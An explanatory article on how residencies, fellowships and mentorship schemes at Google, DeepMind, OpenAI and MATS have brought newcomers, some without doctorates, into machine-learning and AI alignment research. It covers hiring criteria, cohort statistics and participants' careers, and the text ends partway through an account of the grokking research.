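# Lab-run fellowships, residencies and mentorship as routes to recognized expertise in AI alignment

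## How a newcomer comes to count as an alignment expert

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens at labs, the field's term for the companies that train the most capable models, mainly Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the mid-2010s, these companies have taken in newcomers through residencies and fellowships. A residency is a fixed period of paid research inside a lab, usually six to twelve months. A fellowship provides money and a mentor for a fixed period, but often no job at the mentor's company. Lab researchers have also mentored newcomers in training schemes that outside organisations run. Several of these routes are open to people without a doctorate, and some of the people who took them now work as alignment researchers.

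The early programs taught machine learning in general, and a participant could finish as a capable machine-learning researcher without having studied alignment. Alignment researchers work on misalignment, which is only part of the worry about advanced AI. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) separates misalignment risk, which concerns whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risk, which concerns how influential actors will react as such systems arrive.

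### A field with few professors

When labs began to form safety teams, around 2016, almost nobody held a degree in AI safety. An early overview by Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed only a few relatively small institutes working on it, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also listed $10 million that Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. Many academics worked on artificial intelligence, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, most of them did not focus on reducing the risks.

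Musk's money paid for a round of grants in 2015. These were the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which calls the field "nascent". A year and a half later the grantees had produced over 40 academic publications, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), though a handful of busy university groups could match that number. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for a dedicated center at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described this as the funder's biggest grant to the field so far.

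In 2016, a student who wanted to write a doctorate on alignment had very few professors to ask for supervision. Labs also had trouble hiring for alignment work, since hardly any applicants could show a qualification in it.

### What a doctorate does

In an ordinary science, a doctorate serves four purposes. Over several years, the student learns the field's methods and the things nobody writes down, such as which problems are worth a year of work and what a wrong result looks like. The student also produces a thesis that examiners from outside their group have questioned. A supervisor who has watched the student work for years can write a detailed reference and call colleagues on their behalf. Finally, the doctorate gives the student a credential from a university, which a stranger can check in a minute without reading the thesis.

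A lab fellowship can replace some functions of a doctorate better than others. A mentor at a lab can vouch for a newcomer as well as a professor can, and perhaps better if the employer already knows the mentor. The lab's name is at least as well known as most universities' names. A paper written during a fellowship can go to the same conferences and anonymous reviewers as any other paper. But the training looks weaker. A program of ten weeks, or even a year, is too short to teach what a doctoral student learns in four or five years, so it must either admit people who got most of their training elsewhere or prepare its fellows for a narrower kind of work.

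### Signals, sponsors and ability

The university's name is a credential, meaning anything that a stranger can check and take as evidence of ability. Economists have explained why a credential can be worth having even if its holder learned nothing useful while getting it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, treated hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because the employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time after hiring them. The employer therefore has to judge by visible features. Spence used "indices" for features that the applicant cannot alter, such as age, and "signals" for those that the applicant can alter by spending money, time or effort, above all education.

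A signal can separate strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less. Spence showed this with two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker worker 1 and the stronger worker one half, in money or effort, and makes neither better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least t units and 1 to everybody else. Getting t units leaves the weaker worker with 2 − t, which is less than 1 if t is above 1, and the stronger worker with 2 − t/2, which is more than 1 if t is below 2. So for any t between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the education, and employers are right to believe that educated workers are better. Any t in that range is possible, but raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only costs the stronger workers more, without improving the sorting.

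In Spence's model, a requirement can also persist while carrying no information. If half the workers are of each kind and t is below one half, there is a stable arrangement in which everyone gets the education, everyone earns 1.5, and the employer learns nothing about anybody. Spence also pointed out that an employer's beliefs can drive a group out of the market, and the employer then gets no experience that could correct those beliefs. A lab that hired only people with doctorates would similarly get no evidence about how everyone else performs. On this view, a residency open to people without doctorates is a fairly cheap way to get that evidence.

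Spence's theory was meant for people who look for work so rarely that they have no reputation for honest signalling to protect, and the cost of the signal stands in for that reputation. It leaves out the senior researcher who recommends somebody every year and does have a reputation to protect, because a careless recommendation now will make the next one less credible. A newcomer who gets such a recommendation benefits from a reputation that they could not have built alone.

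An established researcher can sponsor a newcomer by lending their name through co-authorship, a reference or a hiring recommendation. The sociologist Ralph Turner used the idea of sponsorship in 1960 to compare American and English schools. Under contest mobility, Turner's name for the American ideal, people compete openly for elite status and win it by their own efforts. Under sponsored mobility, the English ideal, the established elite or its agents choose recruits on some criterion of supposed merit, and nobody can take the status "by any amount of effort or strategy" (Turner, quoted in Noël, 1962). Noël found the contrast overdrawn in a rejoinder, *Sponsored and Contest Mobility in America and England*, objecting that American professions set their own entry standards, so an elite controls entry there too. English children also earned their school places in an examination at the age of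 eleven, which closely resembles a contest.

Noël thought the real difference between the two countries was how explicit the route was. English families knew that the examination counted, while an American pupil might never realise that their choice of courses could count just as much. The objection applies fairly well to lab programs. A fellowship with open applications and a timed coding test is a contest until a mentor picks from the shortlist, and sponsorship after that. Applicants who know no alignment researchers may also misjudge which parts of the process matter most.

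Neither a signal nor a sponsor makes anyone good at research. The most useful terms for describing research ability come from the sociology of science. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes three levels of expertise in a field: none; interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with practitioners; and contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science. Someone who has read the alignment literature closely and argues well about it may have only interactional expertise.

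The main example in Collins and Evans is a group of people who had ability but lacked recognition. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers there had worked near a nuclear plant for decades, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists about sheep and rainwater on those hills. They had no formal qualifications, and the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between who could put their case in the scientists' terms, which is close to what a sponsor does for a newcomer.

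Collins and Evans argue that people whose expertise rests on experience without certificates form small specialist groups, so not just anyone can be an expert. The difficulty is identifying these people in time. If the only test of expertise is whose claims win in the end, experts can be identified only afterwards, a problem Collins and Evans call the expert's regress. People have to make decisions before then, so outsiders rely on social evidence about whether a person belongs to the right networks, has relevant experience and has been reliable before. The problem is severe in alignment because labs must hire before anyone can check which lines of research will keep very capable systems under control.

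### Four marks of recognition

For these programs, recognition means that other people treat someone as an alignment researcher. Four kinds of evidence show that they do.

1. A safety job: the person holds a paid post doing alignment or other AI safety research.
2. A lead-authored paper. In machine learning the lead author is normally the one listed first, who did the largest share of the work.
3. Use by others. Researchers outside the original project cite the work, run its code, or build on its method.
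4. An invitation to mentor newcomers or to help select them.

None of these proves contributory expertise, and they can be doubted for different reasons. If the lab that ran a program also gives the job, both reflect the same employer's judgement. The idea behind a lead-authored paper may have been the mentor's. Use of the work by others is the hardest of the four to obtain as a favour, although a famous co-author certainly helps a paper find readers. Insiders decide who is invited to mentor, and a person who once needed a sponsor can then sponsor others.

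### What safety teams said they wanted

MATS, an independent program founded as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, pairs newcomers with mentors, many of them lab staff. It has twice interviewed the field's employers about whom they hope to hire. In May 2024, yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues reported on the first round, drawing on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and set new directions. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many studies quickly and learn from each. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to be useful in research but do most good as managers and communicators.

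Safety teams at the labs mostly wanted experienced iterators. They had a backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also set a very high bar for software skill, because a weak programmer can be overwhelmed by a lab's codebase. Organisations of ten to thirty people preferred amplifiers to iterators. Many applicants to MATS hoped to be connectors, but hardly anyone was looking for them, partly because a small organisation usually forms around one founder's ideas and has no room for competing ones.

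The types also differ in how easily a stranger can spot them. yams and colleagues thought iterators were fairly easy to recognise from a CV, a publication count or the time taken over a coding test, and added that nearly all of them had already proved themselves in some other field. A few interviewees would have trusted a test to identify connectors, but more thought it takes extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. So a newcomer without a degree has a reasonable chance of showing strangers experimental skill, but a much poorer chance of showing good judgement about what to study, because that requires access to insiders.

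This evidence calls for some caution because MATS merged the answers into a consensus in its own words, so outsiders can't tell which employer held which view, and because it was asking about demand for the kind of people it supplies. But MATS was frank about its own limits. The skills take years to develop and the research phase lasted ten weeks, so yams and colleagues wrote that identification "does a lot of the heavy lifting", and that MATS would rather select applicants who were 90 percent of the way there than train even a fast learner from scratch.

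In the last quarter of 2025 John Teichman conducted 23 further interviews for MATS. Interviewees now gave the most weight in hiring to having worked with the candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ranking these above credentials, interviews and even publications. Teichman traced the preference to a shortage of senior people, since an organisation that cannot spare anyone to supervise a junior cannot risk a bad hire. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, on the grounds that every professor calls their students brilliant, but an assessment from a known safety researcher carried a lot. This fits the point about reputation better than it fits the bare signalling model.

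Employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Some employers told MATS that a three-month program is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce little research but let an employer screen four or five times as many people.

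MATS seems to have changed its view on amplifiers. The 2024 report suggested that they might not need special training, since ordinary careers teach management, but it also noted that too few were arriving. About 18 months later Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote it, told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was the field's low-hanging fruit.

### The main programs, by starting date

- 2016: Google Brain Residency, later the Google AI Residency, for general machine-learning research.
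- 2018: OpenAI Scholars, which offered stipends and mentors for the study of deep learning and ended in 2021.
- 2018: OpenAI Fellows, a paid research apprenticeship at the company.
- 2021: MATS, for alignment research under mentors from labs and elsewhere.
- 2022: OpenAI Residency, a paid route into the company for people from other fields.
- 2025: Anthropic Fellows Program, for funded and mentored safety research; Anthropic has also run residencies.
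- 2026: OpenAI Safety Fellowship, for safety research by people outside the company.

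## The Google Brain and Google AI residencies, and entry to DeepMind

Google launched the Google Brain Residency in October 2015. It offered newcomers twelve months of research alongside the staff of Google Brain, the company's team for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Google presented the residency as a way to start a career in machine-learning research, and the offer did not include alignment. DeepMind was separate from Brain until Google merged the two in 2023, and it hired people for alignment work directly. Even so, a member of DeepMind's safety team said in 2018 that the Brain residency was one of the few substitutes for a doctorate.

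### Twelve months at Brain

Applying was much like applying to graduate school. For the 2018 intake, applications opened in October and closed in January, interviews ran through February and March, and successful applicants heard by early April. Google (2017) asked in its flyer for a degree "or equivalent practical experience" in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or statistics, and for evidence of programming skill. Applicants could have done research in another field, or very little research, as long as they strongly wanted to do more.

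Google wrote on the program's page that residents would spend their first two weeks on company orientation and introductory classes in deep learning. Each resident then had a week to finish a small project while choosing longer projects and mentors. Residents could pick a project from a list or propose one, and the project determined the mentor. They could work with several mentors at once and change them as their projects changed, whereas doctoral students usually depend on one supervisor. So by the end of the year, a few senior researchers might know a resident's work well enough to recommend them.

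Colin Raffel joined the first class straight after a doctorate that mostly concerned machine learning for music. In *My year at Brain*, Raffel wrote that the residency was like the first year of a doctorate without the classes for someone new to the field, and like one of the later years for someone with experience. A typical day began with an hour or two of reading papers, followed by writing code for experiments. As a student, Raffel had spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks, but at Google it was easy to use dozens or even hundreds.

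Raffel's first project mostly failed. The network was meant to shorten a sequence by deciding, element by element, what to keep, and in doing so discover structure such as the words within a sentence. On a standard speech-recognition test, it got about 30 percent of the speech sounds wrong, compared with about 17 percent for the best systems. But the same mechanism proved useful for attention, which lets a model look back over its input as it produces each piece of output. Ordinary attention goes over the whole input every time, whereas Raffel's version could only move forward, so the model could start its output before the input had finished and needed far less computation on long sequences. Other teams at Google already had code for models with attention, so Raffel could try the method in four codebases. The work led to a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

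Someone working alone on one GPU might have got as far as the failed experiment, but Google's computers and other people's code probably helped a good deal in turning it into a conference paper within the year.

Raffel had planned to leave for a postdoc but stayed at Brain as a research scientist. Melody Guan, another member of the first class, started with much less background. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) quotes Guan, who came from statistics, physics and chemistry and was first exposed to deep learning and serious programming during the residency year. Guan had planned to do a doctorate in statistics but enrolled in computer science at Stanford.

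### The first class

The first class of 27 residents arrived in June 2016. In *Google Brain Residency Program*, Dean and Phillips (2017) described a mix of new graduates, with degrees from bachelor's to doctorate, and people with years of industry experience. The graduates' subjects ranged from computer science, physics and mathematics to biology and neuroscience. Google's posts did not give the number of applicants or of residents at each level, so outsiders can't work out how selective the program was or exactly how many residents already held a degree in science or mathematics.

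Most of them probably did, judging by the entry requirements and by six residents whom Google profiled for the 2018 intake. Two of the six had doctorates, in epidemiology and theoretical physics, and two had master's degrees in computer science, from Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Sara Hooker had worked in industry for a few years and taught a machine-learning course in Nairobi. Ishaan Gulrajani, the only one who mentioned leaving college without a degree, had dropped out to start a company but had then worked as a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal. Google chose these people to attract applicants and was encouraging people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply, so the profiles may well overstate how varied the residents were.

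Seven months into the program, the residents had submitted 21 papers, 14 of them to ICLR, another main conference. A resident was first author on nine of those 14, including Barret Zoph's paper with Quoc Le, a researcher at Brain, on using one neural network to design others. By July 2017, the class had published more than 30 papers and had 18 more under review. Some residents thus had a paper as first author within a year, although every paper in the January list had at least one co-author from outside the residency.

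When the year ended, many residents took full-time jobs at Google Brain. Others started doctorates at universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. Google gave no figures for either group, so nobody can calculate the program's conversion rate, the share of participants the lab hired afterward.

For residents who went on to a doctorate, the program was a step towards the usual qualification rather than a substitute for it, and it may have been a very useful step. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, advised students to publish at least one paper before applying for a doctorate, because a paper lets a university judge whether the applicant can do research. Many students would find it hard to publish one, but a resident at Brain had a year and several mentors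 to help.

### Growth and an unannounced end

Google took 35 people into the second class in July 2017. It soon renamed the program the Google AI Residency and opened it to research teams outside Brain, such as machine perception. The 2018 class was the first to work in offices around the world, according to Google (2018). Meckley (2019) reported in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* that the program had grown to nearly 100 residents from nine locations by November 2019. Residents in the next cycle would be able to extend their twelve months to eighteen.

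Google was therefore still expanding the residency at the end of 2019. It does not appear to have announced the program's closure or explained why it stopped. Reuters' *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (2021) is about a different program, the Engineering Residency, for entry-level engineers from underrepresented backgrounds. Google decided to replace that program after participants complained of unequal pay, and nothing connects the decision to the research residency.

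X, a sister company of Google, still used the name "AI Residency" in 2025 for a program lasting from four months to a year. But X's *2025 PhD / Masters Residency* was open only to people already enrolled in a master's or doctoral program in computer science, so Gulrajani could not have applied.

### How close the residents came to safety research

Some residents worked on problems that safety researchers also cared about. One project from the second class produced an algorithm that let robots learn by trial and error while avoiding states they could not get back from. Another found that some adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, also fool people who see the image only briefly. A project from the third class improved detection of inputs unlike anything in a model's training data.

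Leike raised all three problems in the 2018 interview: how a system can explore without doing something irreversible, why tiny changes to an image defeat a classifier, and why neural networks give confident answers about inputs that are unlike their training data. Leike also said that anyone who could already do machine-learning research had all the skills that AI safety research needed, since both use the same tools. Leike thought people worried too much about getting into safety quickly and too little about building up skill first.

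If Leike was right, a year at Brain was good preparation for alignment research even if the resident never studied alignment. This is plausible for running experiments but less convincing for choosing problems. Someone can teach a robot to avoid dead ends without asking whether the method would still work on a system far more capable than its supervisors. Residents chose their own projects, so whether they considered that question depended on their interests and their mentors. A former resident could show an employer a year of machine-learning research at a famous lab, but the employer would have had to look elsewhere for evidence that the resident understood alignment.

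Three residents show how close the program came to safety work. After the residency, Raffel joined Ian Goodfellow's group at Brain, planning to spend much of the time on machine-learning security and on adversarial training, which makes models more robust by training them on adversarial examples. Hooker joined the residency to study how transparent, secure and private algorithms are once people use them, so the program can hardly have created that interest. Justin Gilmer, from the first class, co-wrote a 2017 paper on SVCCA, a method for comparing what different layers or networks have learned. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. These subjects bear on whether people can trust a model, but none of the work was alignment research.

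### Scientists and engineers at DeepMind

DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016. Leike joined it by the conventional academic route, after degrees in mathematics and computer science, a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University, and about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute. The team was then so small that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed Leike. Applicants usually also had to pass a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning.

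DeepMind divided its technical staff into research scientists and research engineers. Leike said the engineers were extremely good at building models and making them work, which left the scientists more time for conceptual questions. Employers usually required researchers to have a doctorate. Leike mentioned some exceptions, including people who had left a doctorate halfway to join an industry lab, and gave the Google Brain Residency as one way to get similar experience. Research engineers did not strictly need a doctorate, but they had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and keep up with the research.

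For a newcomer without a doctorate, engineering was therefore the more realistic way onto the safety team. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, an 80,000 Hours guide by a Google Brain engineer from the same year, said that other safety teams were also hiring engineers and that some wanted a growing number. But on Leike's account, scientists had more say over which questions to study.

Leike described the doctorate as a package of skills that happen to be useful in research. The team wanted to hire more people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, but too few of them were excited about safety. Leike also warned against starting out as an independent safety researcher, because people who did so tended not to be very successful. A newcomer in 2018 who followed this advice would have learned machine learning at an established institution and turned to alignment later.

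By 2022 DeepMind had two alignment teams, and *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment* described the boundaries between jobs as "blurry". Scientists still needed more research experience and more papers, software engineers had to be better at building large systems, and research engineers came somewhere in between. But research engineers could propose and lead projects if they were capable of it. One had recently been the last author on a paper, the position usually given in machine learning to the senior person who supervised the work, so an engineer could earn some of the standing that had mostly gone to scientists.

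Rohin Shah, a researcher on the Alignment team, answered applicants' questions underneath the advertisement. Every scientist would have a coding interview, but there was no fixed bar. Shah could imagine hiring someone who did badly at coding if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning, because many of the team's projects were mainly conceptual. This gave the conceptual thinkers whom MATS calls connectors a limited chance of being hired. Shah also said the application form asked directly about interest in alignment because, without that question, many people sent no cover letter or one that did not mention alignment, and the team could not tell whether they lacked interest or had just not explained it.

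Three years later, the formal requirement was weaker still. Shah (2025), in *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, told applicants that engineers did not need a doctorate, and that scientists could do without one if they could show comparable research skill. Applicants did not need to have read hundreds of alignment papers, although the team would look for a grasp of the basic reasons for working on alignment. Shah added that people often overestimated what the team was looking for. It is hard to know how much this changed hiring in practice, because DeepMind has not published how many of its safety scientists lack a doctorate, and scientists without one still have to show research skill in some other way.

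### Entry in 2026

DeepMind does not appear to have ever run a residency for safety research, but it does take interns. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* offers paid placements of 12 to 24 weeks with research, science and engineering teams across Google, but only to people enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral program.

Everyone else applies for an ordinary job. In July 2026 the safety team was hiring for a role it thinks of as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards science and others towards engineering. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that applicants did not necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depended more on engineering, but that researchers had to be fairly skilled engineers.

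Farquhar and Shah strongly encouraged applicants to include a plain note on why they would fit and why they wanted to join. A staff member would read it along with the CV. Applicants who pass this stage have a short screening interview, and a fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews on a range of topics. The last few then talk to particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

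Applicants may use AI coding agents without limit in the engineering interviews, and the team expects most applicants who choose not to use them to fail. It cares mostly about how productive a person will be with them. This may help newcomers who think well about experiments but write code slowly. The team also puts a lot of weight on whether applicants believe that very capable AI may arrive soon and could threaten humanity, which Farquhar and Shah found especially hard to judge from a CV. A career in general machine learning, such as the Brain residency used to start, would not be enough to show that an applicant believes this.

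The formal advertisements require more experience than the informal posts suggest. For a post in London, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, at least three years in software development or machine learning, and experience of working with research teams. In August Google advertised the same job in the United States at $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity. For scientists, a doctorate still appears to be the standard, though Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* also accepts "equivalent practical experience".

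A recent graduate with no research experience is too late for the student placements and too early in their career for the engineering job. The Brain residency took people at that stage. DeepMind's safety staff now train some such graduates outside the company. Shah reported that about ten members of the team supervised some 50 outside researchers in the year before February 2025, and that those projects led to about 25 papers. Some of this supervision happens through MATS, where DeepMind's Neel Nanda has been a mentor. Farquhar and Shah describe such mentoring as a substantial investment in the field, and many of the people the team has advised now work full-time in safety. Some are at DeepMind, but many went to Anthropic, OpenAI or the British government's AI Security Institute.

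## OpenAI Scholars and OpenAI Fellows, 2018 to 2021

OpenAI started two programs for newcomers in 2018. The OpenAI Scholars program paid people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering to study deep learning full time. The OpenAI Fellows program was a six-month paid apprenticeship for people moving into AI research from other fields. OpenAI designed neither to train alignment researchers, and the OpenAI Residency replaced both in 2022. By then OpenAI had offered a former participant a job on its Alignment team, and another had led a paper that interpretability researchers still build on.

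### Three months of guided self-study

Applicants to the first Scholars class had to belong to an underrepresented group, have permission to work in the United States, and live in an American time zone. They also had to be comfortable programming in Python and able to follow two online articles, one on calculus and one on linear algebra. OpenAI (2018) called it a common myth that people need a doctorate to work in AI, and said many of its own employees had none. Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* reports that Larissa Schiavo, who led the program, thought people of color were more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a doctorate. A program for software engineers could therefore reach people whom the academic route had missed.

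Each Scholar received $7,500 a month, $25,000 in cloud computing credit, and a mentor from OpenAI or the wider community. The mentor met the Scholar by video call for at least an hour a week, answered questions between calls, and helped design a final project. Scholars could work from home, and those near San Francisco could have a desk at OpenAI's office.

In return, Scholars had to publish a weekly blog post about what they had learned, which materials had helped, and what still puzzled them. One post, *Getting Started @OpenAI* (2020), lists the papers on attention that the Scholar's mentor had suggested, so any reader could follow the same course. Scholars also had to complete and release an open-source project by the end of the program. The first class presented its projects at OpenAI's office, at a demo day open to anyone interested. Someone studying alone could have written a blog and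 released code, but would have had more trouble getting researchers to look at them.

Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer at Microsoft, had applied unsuccessfully to several companies' AI residencies before joining the first class of Scholars. Rhodes (2018) described the program in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* as 13 weeks of intensive self-study "with a touch of guidance" from the mentor. Scholars wrote their own syllabus, and nearly all of them planned too much. Rhodes trained a system on about 20,000 music reviews to write comments on songs, but had not kept any data out of training to test the finished model. By the time Rhodes needed this test set, there was no time to collect more data. A daily supervisor might well have noticed the problem in the first month. Rhodes found the summer worthwhile and praised the mentoring, but also called the program quite unstructured and thought OpenAI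 could do more to prepare Scholars for the job market.

Christina Kim, from the last class, made a similar complaint in OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024). Kim said that Scholars were rather isolated from OpenAI's teams because they worked on their own projects, although it helped to have eight other people struggling with the same things.

OpenAI made the program longer and raised the stipend over its four classes:

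| Class | Length | Stipend per month | Total per Scholar | Final projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 |
| 2019 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 |
| 2020 | 4 months | $8,500 | $34,000 | 7 |
| 2020–21 | 6 months | $10,000 | $60,000 | 9 |

The last class ran from October 2020 to April 2021, according to OpenAI's advertisement. Six months gave Scholars time to learn the basics and then do some research.

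### Who got in

More than 700 people applied for the eight places in 2018, and OpenAI scored every application against a standard list of criteria. For the 2019 class, it chose eight from 550 applicants (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI accepted between 1 and 1.5 percent of applicants for each class, so the Scholars were highly selected even though they were new to the subject.

Six of the first eight Scholars were women, and none was a white man. Several already had strong credentials. Christine McLeavey (then Christine Payne) had graduated joint top of the class at Princeton with a physics degree, then studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford. Munashe Shumba had a computer engineering degree from Brown University and had spent several years at Google. Others had less usual backgrounds, including a painter who developed software and a former ballerina who had become a technology journalist.

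In 2018 the first of OpenAI's three selection criteria was "Impact on you", which asked applicants to explain why the grant and mentoring would help them do something they could not otherwise do. This favored people for whom the program would make a difference over people who would probably succeed anyway. OpenAI dropped the criterion for the second class and listed technical skills first, followed by self-motivation and community building. For the third class, OpenAI (2019) also required at least two years of software engineering. The changes probably improved the projects, but they make it harder to tell how much of a Scholar's later success came from the program.

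OpenAI guaranteed everyone in the second class a full-time job interview, which most outsiders would have struggled to get. Personal contacts still mattered to some Scholars. Kim, a software engineer at startups, became interested in OpenAI's work partly because several roommates were researchers there, then studied alone and applied to the program.

### The Fellows program

Fellows worked much more closely with OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) describes a six-month program. For the first two months, Fellows worked through a curriculum, learned about OpenAI's projects and wrote a research proposal. They spent the other four carrying out the proposal with a mentor, and could join one of the research teams. OpenAI paid them about as much as interns at selective software companies in the San Francisco area. It gave priority to applicants who could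 join full-time afterward, so the program also served as a long job trial.

Applicants needed no formal background in AI, but they had to show their interest through past projects or serious self-study. In its advertisement for the February 2019 class, OpenAI also looked for people who had worked on research projects. The same advertisement invited students to apply for internships, for which OpenAI valued a strong scientific record, especially first-author papers. A physicist or geneticist who had published nothing on machine learning would have had little chance of an internship but could be a good candidate for a fellowship.

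The first class of Fellows had six members: Karl Cobbe, Yilun Du, Sam McCandlish, Josh Meier, Johannes Otterbach and Xingyou Song. All six wrote or contributed to papers, and OpenAI hired "a number" of them. Hall (2018) wrote in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that each had gone from machine-learning beginner to core contributor in six months. They already had research experience, though; McCandlish, for example, had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford. The second class also had six members, and OpenAI hired them all (OpenAI, 2019).

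### One in six of the technical staff

When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said that its mentorship programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires over the previous three years, and that these people made up one in six of its technical staff. That was a large share to recruit from programs for newcomers, and it implies a technical staff of somewhat over 120.

The figure combines both programs and covers all kinds of technical jobs. Kim, for example, became a software engineer on the Applied AI team. OpenAI did not say how many of the hires worked on safety, or whether the figure included people who had since left. It also did not say how many people took part in total. The four Scholars classes produced 32 final projects and the first two Fellows classes had 12 members, but at least two people took part in both programs, and OpenAI ran further Fellows classes without publishing their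 size. OpenAI probably hired around half of all participants, or somewhat fewer. The share was almost certainly higher for Fellows, whom OpenAI chose partly because they could stay.

### Careers after the programs

Jonathan Ward had the most direct route into alignment. Ward was a Scholar and then a Fellow, and OpenAI said in its announcement of the Residency that Ward would return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on the Alignment team. Ward credited the mentor, computing tools and community at OpenAI with a better "research taste", the judgement that a doctorate usually teaches, and a quicker path to interesting questions. A safety job is one of the four marks of recognition, but Ward's was at the company that had run both programs, so the staff who hired Ward had probably seen a lot of Ward's work or could ask someone who had.

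McLeavey also went through both programs, after a year of online courses. In the same announcement, McLeavey called the Scholars program "my foot in the door" and said the mentoring strongly influenced MuseNet, McLeavey's music generation project. By then McLeavey was managing OpenAI's Multimodal team, which worked on models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

In 2020, two years after starting as a Scholar, McLeavey mentored a new one. OpenAI's list of that year's projects shows two more mentors from the first Fellows class, Cobbe and Otterbach, so former participants mentored three of the seven Scholars who presented. An invitation to mentor is another of the four marks, and the three mentors received it quickly, but as machine-learning researchers. McLeavey rose at OpenAI from a beginner's program without ever moving into alignment.

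McCandlish is the best-known Fellow to have worked on safety. McCandlish became a research lead at OpenAI, worked on its AI safety team and built a group to study how models improve with scale, then co-founded Anthropic, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*. McCandlish already had a doctorate in physics, so needed a way to change fields more than a substitute for research training.

Kamal Ndousse, a Scholar in 2020, studied how AI agents learn from watching one another. Ndousse later co-authored a paper with McCandlish, Neel Nanda and others, led by Nelson Elhage, on reverse-engineering transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Other researchers have since cited it, including in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). But Elhage's paper had 25 authors, so it is weaker evidence about Ndousse than a lead-authored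 paper would be.

### Alethea Power and grokking

McLeavey's Scholar in 2020 was Alethea Power, whose project examined how GPT-2, an early language model, represents grammar. Less than two years later, Power was leading a team at OpenAI and was first author of the paper that introduced the term "grokking" to machine learning.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. Power's team used 97 numbers and gave each its own symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on some of the entries in a table and tested it on the rest.

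When trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It had memorized them, and its answers to the other half were no better than chance. Engineers would normally stop training there, but somewhere after 100,000 steps the network began to get unseen examples right, and by about a million steps it was right on almost all of them. Power and colleagues named this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a science-fiction novel.

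The team made the discovery by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, Power said in a 2022 conference talk quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). The team then confirmed the effect with other tasks and networks. The effect took much longer to appear with less training data. For one table, when the network was trained on between 25 and 30 percent of the entries, removing one more percent of the data increased the time by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling a network's internal numbers toward zero, helped more than anything else the team tried. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives.

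When the team plotted how a network represented the numbers, the points sometimes formed a circle. The paper did not explain what calculation the network was doing. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped by then because Chris Olah, who led it, had left to help found Anthropic.

People elsewhere worked out the calculation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained an even simpler network to add numbers on a clock of 113 and then took it apart. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines two numbers with an identity from school trigonometry:

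cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

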